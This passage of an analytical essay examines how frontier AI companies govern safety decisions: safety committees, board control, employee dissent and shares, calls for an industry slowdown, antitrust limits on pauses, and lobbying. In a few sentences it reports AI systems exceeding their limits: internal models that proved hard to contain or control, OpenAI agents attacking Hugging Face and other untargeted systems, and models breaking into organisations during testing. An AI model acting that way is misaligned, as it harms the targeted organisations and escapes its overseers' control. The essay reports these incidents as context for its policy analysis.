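OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power over releases. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors.

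Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring as well, also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which always lets directors consider profit. State officials can also act if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them. Anthropic has no publicly known comparable agreement.

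If the same dispute arose at OpenAI, an internal group of safety advisers would recommend waiting, and Altman could overrule them. The committee could then stop the release without a majority of the company's board. In theory, this is a better check on a chief executive than Anthropic's.

Whether the foundation can put safety before profit in practice depends on how independent it is. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overseeing themselves. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, joined the foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals,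 but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well the company is run because it has to publish so little.

A board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to do it, as OpenAI's history shows. On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. An outside review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, led to the firing, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if directors blocked a dangerous model. Staff could accept a halt to one release much more easily than the loss of a popular boss,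 so the committee may find its power easier to use.

#### The missing word

The Delaware condition makes the wording of OpenAI's mission more important, because directors must apply that mission when they make decisions about safety. The non-profit has stated its mission in its tax filings every year, and Gioino (2026) compares the versions in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

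| Tax year | How OpenAI described its aim |
|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free of any need for financial return, and to help the world build safe AI |
| 2021 | To build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, with the same freedom from financial return, and to deploy safe AI responsibly |
| 2022–2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity", again with that freedom |
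| 2024 | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI says it changed the words and the approach to serve the same goal, which it had planned to reach mainly by trying to build safe AI and share the benefits. But Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it signals that profit now has a higher priority than safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold either the foundation's board or the company's board accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it.

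OpenAI's explanation is partly right. Its 2018 charter already used nearly the same words as the 2024 filing, so the company didn't invent them for its investors. Anthropic's stated purpose doesn't contain the word "safe" either, though it calls for "responsible" development. And OpenAI apparently gave its team on superhuman AI much less computing power than it had promised while the old wording was still in place.

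Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. A director could argue that releasing a risky model benefits humanity because it will speed up medicine, and a critic would find nothing specific in the new mission to cite in reply. The filing also dropped the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return, which seems at least as significant as the loss of "safely". OpenAI now depends on investors who expect a return, so the phrase had become plainly untrue and removing it was honest. But the change also removed the mission's only instruction to directors to ignore financial pressure.

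### Google, Meta and xAI

At the larger companies, one or two people could usually end a dispute over a release. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet and has no separate board that could overrule its parent. Its founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. If Demis Hassabis wanted three more months of testing and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not, Hassabis couldn't appeal to a trust or a foundation. He could threaten to resign, and losing him would seriously hurt the company. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the shareholder votes.

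Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and has about 60% of the shareholder votes. Meta says in its framework that it won't release a model that reaches the "high" risk level, but nobody in the company can stop Zuckerberg from changing the framework.

xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. It is now part of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive and controls most of the votes. A safety researcher there would have to persuade Musk or someone who reports to him.

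Founder control can also protect safety. Unlike most chief executives, Zuckerberg could hold back a model for a year and his shareholders couldn't remove him. Anthropic's founders have adopted the same arrangement, but they divide the power among seven people and leave at least three board seats to the trust. Anthropic therefore depends less on one person's judgement than Meta or SpaceX does.

### Staff who object

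Directors get most of their information from management. The people who train and test a model may notice a problem months before the board hears about it, and a company can't easily replace them. They can object inside the company, talk to journalists or resign.

Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, and OpenAI had lost one of the people most likely to object the next time. In those two weeks OpenAI also set up its Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman until he left it that September. The timing suggests that the resignation and bad publicity influenced the decision to create the committee, although OpenAI was about to train a new model and may have planned it anyway.

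Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew even more attention. Nolan reports that it made headlines around the world and that Coxon accused the company of recklessness for continuing to develop advanced AI. The resignation led Evan Hubinger to speak publicly about extinction, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development that same month. But Coxon did not get what he wanted, and he joined the November protest against the company.

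Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees. When it had 200, management could not have gone ahead with an unsafe model if 100 of them had refused to work on it. Those 100 people would be about 2% of the staff today, though they would have more influence if they ran the tests.

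*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some of these models proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

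OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. A few days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The employees may have influenced that decision, or they may have been describing a debate that management was already having. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many work on safety or have seen the models. Still, employees whose shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models have little financial reason to invent this story.

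Anthropic's reply also points to a gap in the checks on both companies. A safety committee's power to halt a release does not apply to a model that the company uses every day to write code and run experiments but never plans to release. Anthropic's framework covers development as well as release, but in most cases it leaves the decision to the chief executive and one other executive. Employees may be the only people who can notice a problem with an internal model.

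### What shares do to dissent

Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion just after the company went public, according to NPR. The average is about $44 million each, though early staff surely own far more than recent recruits. If a three-month delay cut the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Each founder has more than $20 billion and would lose over $1 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, but a founder who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to keep it high.

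Money can also make it easier to object. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, worth about $4.4 million on average. Someone with that much money can resign without worrying about losing their salary. Employees who own at least $2 million in shares outright could also sue the board for failing to balance profit against the public interest, which outsiders can't do unless they buy shares.

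The effect probably depends on whether employees can keep their shares when they leave or speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Kokotajlo's refusal was a far more costly signal than most of what the companies have done, but few employees will act as a check on their company if they have to give up most of what they own.

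Employees' shares may also have influenced the revolt that brought Altman back. OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their stock at a valuation of around $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. That gave them a strong financial reason to take his side whatever they thought of the board's complaint, though many were surely also loyal to him or angry at how little the board had explained.

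Tallarita expects the share price to affect Anthropic's decisions too, because investors will put pressure on the company when a safety measure hurts profits. Amodei responded to such concerns on the day of the listing, saying the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its models and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The pause at the end of November is an early sign that he meant it, but the available evidence ends within days of the pause, so its cost is still unknown.

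Anthropic keeps its trustees free of any financial interest in the company, and it could do something similar for the employees who decide whether a model passes its safety tests. It could pay them in cash, or let them exchange their Anthropic shares for a broad market fund when they take the job. They would then lose no money by recommending a delay, and the directors voting on it would have one less reason to doubt their advice.

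## Do companies ask for the rules their warnings imply?

Directors, trustees and employees can slow down only their own company. If the companies are right about the dangers, the public also needs rules that bind every company, and in 2026 several of their leaders began to say so. In January, Dario Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for a slowdown.

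### The calls to slow down

Anthropic moved first, on June 4, with *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, each would need a way to check on the others, and somebody would have to decide what starts and ends the pause. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that kept going in secret could inherit the lead. Anthropic said only that it expects it would act under conditions that nobody can yet meet, although Fortune (2026) reported the paper as urging an industry-wide pause.

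Four days later OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). It calls for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when safety needs time to catch up. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also list building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three goals. They say safety researchers will need AI's help to make enough progress. The goal is reasonable if automated research improves safety at least as fast as capability, but they give no evidence that it will.

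Both companies also asked for American legislation. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company said it expected early AI self-improvement to increase the competitive pressure on developers. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

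In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going further: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside a developer with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed to this alone, and wants governments to require it of the others |
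| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | All frontier companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law is an obstacle |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | Governments |

The one step Anthropic took alone does not slow anything down. Evaluators could check a promise about speed, but Anthropic had not yet made one. David Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks. He says in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank.

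Amodei asked for some of these rules in November, in his second essay on pacing. He says a law should require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and should limit both AI self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release or even its use inside the company. His most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks.

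Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If developers used the 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. In September Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", but on these estimates his main proposal would gain a few months.

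#### Who agreed to what

Altman replied within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He set no limit on OpenAI's speed. Three days earlier, though, the company's head of global affairs had called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

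In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes Elon Musk as writing "Dario is right" but reports no promise from him. Berkowitz adds that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk profits when Anthropic grows.

Demis Hassabis does not appear in Berkowitz's account of that day. In January he had said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor stopped, and Google DeepMind later took part in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. So he seems to accept the principle, but that is much less than endorsing Amodei's three steps.

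The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, were unenthusiastic. President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. But later that month the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

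### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Many people suspected that Amodei was protecting his company's position. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that the concern is genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

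Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose a rival needs three months of work to catch up with the leader's current model. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the rival needs six months, so the leader stays ahead longer. If the rule slows only the most capable models, the rival catches up sooner. Anthropic says it wants the second kind, which would hold back the best models but not those catching up. Amodei's waiting period fits this description, since it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Depending on the wording, though, a rival that reached the same level a month later might have to wait too.

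The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the complaint more fully, arguing that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford mandatory independent testing. The complaint is strong against a rule that covers everyone, but weaker against one that covers only frontier models, because a single training run for such a model already costs more than most start-ups have.

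Open models raise a separate problem because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers. A regulator with the power to block models would therefore have good reason to be stricter with open ones, even if Anthropic had never asked. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so such a rule would hurt some of its competitors but not Anthropic itself. OpenAI has published the weights of some models, and Lehane says frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

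AI companies may also want a shared slowdown because it could save them money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the largest model may not be the best sales pitch. OpenAI is burning cash quickly and would burn less if it could train fewer models without falling behind. Anthropic would save less because it can't cancel most of its computing contracts. It could move chips from research to paying customers, but if it mainly wanted to cut the cost of the race, it probably would not have signed up for so much capacity just before asking for a slowdown.

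The Chinese government's suspicion is easier to understand. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", and he supports three bills in Congress to tighten chip controls (Mowshowitz names them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). While Washington cuts off its supply of chips, a Chinese developer could reasonably see an offer to slow down together as an offer to stay behind. Favaro and Clark's conditions require labs in several countries to take part, which the chip controls make harder to achieve. Amodei answers that the American lead gives democracies time to be careful.

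Anthropic's standard reply is that stopping alone would not be useful. Favaro and Clark write that one lab could pause immediately but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Economic models of races broadly support this view, since in them a firm that slows down alone usually loses more than it gains. But the reply is more convincing from a company that supports binding rules when legislators propose them, which a company can do without waiting for its competitors.

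### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American law makes a voluntary agreement between companies risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a coordinated pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

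Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe affecting people outside the market, but no company's lawyer could count on that. He compares several designs for a pause, some of them from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a failed safety test triggers the pause.

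| Design | Antitrust risk | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Probably not, since nobody can rely on the others |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work | Possibly |
| The labs sign a formal agreement to pause | High; a court might condemn it without considering the reasons | More likely |
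| Congress requires a pause when a model reaches a threshold | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Yes, within the United States, if regulators enforce it |

The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. Felstead recommends new guidance from antitrust agencies in the short term and legislation if Congress can pass it.

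In his September essay, Amodei said companies would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They want an injunction and triple damages for an alleged agreement to improve competing products more slowly (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

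The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The case looks weak on what is public so far. Altman agreed with a general aim and promised to admit evaluators, and Musk's three words would make a very vague contract. The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies agreed on something, and weeks of private talks might have produced only a shared method of testing. The companies' most natural defence is that they never slowed down, which would cast doubt on the September promises. Even a weak case can frighten a company's lawyers, because triple damages on a large share of the country's AI subscriptions would be enormous.

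Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption could help four dominant companies agree on much more than safety. But Amodei asked for a narrow one, and he asked in public, which companies setting up a cartel don't usually do. The better objection is that much of what he wanted needed no exemption. Any developer can admit evaluators, delay its own training runs or support a bill without talking to a competitor.

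### After the warnings

The companies kept competing. OpenAI cancelled one model that autumn but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic kept releasing models until its pause at the end of that month. Amodei had said in September that pacing did not mean halting training, so these releases broke no promise, but they do show how little the industry had agreed to.

Anthropic also went ahead with its listing, although Karpf thought a sufficiently worried company would have delayed it. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told *Fortune* that a listing would be "ill-advised" then, which put OpenAI's off until at least 2027 (Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Safety may have been part of his reason. But OpenAI was losing more than it earned, and it had already said when announcing its confidential filing in June that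 a listing "may be a while". It therefore gave up less by waiting than Anthropic would have.

Shares in AI companies fell on the Monday after the essay, but Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would hold the calls for a slowdown against the companies. He told CNBC, in a remark Randall quotes, that a genuine slowdown would mean no listing, no more computing and no more training, and "that's not what they're saying". Anthropic had also kept signing very large computing contracts until August. These contracts are a more serious inconsistency than the listing, because a company can raise money and still obey a limit on the pace of development, but the contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to resist a limit that lasts for years.

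### What the companies lobbied for

Before 2026, legislators had already given AI companies several chances to accept binding rules. The most demanding proposal was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said the federal government should make such rules. A year earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

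In July 2024, Anthropic asked California to drop a proposed new regulator from its AI safety bill and to punish companies only after a disaster, not for poor precautions. Legislators accepted much of this, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without formally endorsing it. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

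Two years later, Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model before it does any harm, which is stricter than the enforcement his company had asked California to remove. He would presumably say that the models of 2024 were much less dangerous. That is consistent with his other statements, but the veto also left the country without an enforcement system it could have been testing since then.

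SB 53, California's later law, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Lehane now lists it among the laws OpenAI has supported, but in August 2025 he asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the US government. Supporting SB 53 was not expensive for either company, because both already had frameworks and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

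New York's RAISE Act also shows that companies find it easier to support safety laws once legislators have removed the parts that would change their behaviour. Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the first version as too broad, and both companies expressed support after Governor Kathy Hochul narrowed it in December 2025.

The companies divide more clearly over federal limits on state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and Google also wanted federal law to override state law. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to block state AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and senators voted 99–1 to remove it. The ban would have saved Anthropic money, as it would have for the other large developers,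 so the company opposed it against its own financial interest.

OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's position. By September 2026 Lehane wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acts, and endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. He attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Yet in April, according to *WIRED*, OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for some mass-casualty disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Amodei wrote in November that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

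In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code went beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed the whole code, but it had lobbied in 2023 for lighter rules on models like its own. In July 2025, its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act.

| Developer | Risk its leaders or documents state | Rule it supported | Rule it opposed or tried to weaken |
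|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A 25% chance of things going very badly (Amodei) | SB 53; government power to block models; chip controls | Early version of SB 1047; federal ban on state AI laws; Illinois liability shield |
| OpenAI | Losing control of superintelligence | RAISE Act; SB 53, with reservations; a federal law for frontier developers only | SB 1047; state AI rules in general, in 2025 |
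| Google | A non-zero chance of catastrophe (Hassabis) | The EU code, with objections | SB 1047; state AI laws |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | A single federal standard | SB 1047; the EU code; state AI laws |
| xAI | About a 20% chance of annihilation (Musk) | SB 1047; the EU code's safety chapter | The rest of the EU code; California's law on disclosing training data |
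| Mistral | Plays the dangers down | The EU code | Stricter EU rules on general-purpose models |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Little public discussion | No known position on these laws | No known position on these laws |

If leaders acted on their stated fears, xAI would want the strictest rules and Mistral the loosest. Mistral's position fits this pattern, as does Musk's support for SB 1047, but xAI's later record does not. Google is perhaps the most disappointing, because it has lobbied much like any other large technology firm while Hassabis has warned of catastrophe for years.

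#### Campaign money

Companies and their leaders also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national standard and few state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave it $25 million that year. The couple gave the same amount to a group supporting President Trump. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

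OpenAI now praises the law, but its president, Brockman, gave money to a group that tried to defeat the law's author. OpenAI didn't fund the group itself, and Brockman may spend his own money as he likes. But if Congress proposed a similar law, voters would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI would support or oppose it.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about half a day's revenue and less than a fifth of what Leading the Future started with. According to the *New York Times*, Meta set aside $65 million for state races, mostly to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic's donation is consistent with its warnings, but it also bought influence over rules that will govern its competitors, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than support for a rule that would burden Anthropic itself.

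#### Rules that would hurt the company asking for them

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. A company trying to do this would probably ask for rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Chip controls partly fit, since they hold back Chinese developers and Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese-controlled companies. But Anthropic's policy chief renewed her call for the controls while Nvidia, which makes the chips and wants to sell them, was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in the company. Her call at least risked annoying a supplier and possible shareholder.

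The waiting period, which would keep a company's newest model out of research for two or three months, is the best example of a proposal against a company's own interest. Anthropic would lose a lot from it, because Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. A developer whose models are less useful for research would lose less. The 14-day version already slows Anthropic somewhat, and its competitors are not required to do the same.

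OpenAI has also supported rules of this kind. One of the California bills it endorsed, SB 1119, requires age checks, risk assessments and audits for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The bill would cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because ChatGPT has far more young users than Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults. OpenAI had already built some of the protections after families sued it. OpenAI also wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during testing, and its own models had caused the most serious known break-in of this kind.

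Google and Meta have not publicly made a comparable proposal, though both could easily afford to. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million.
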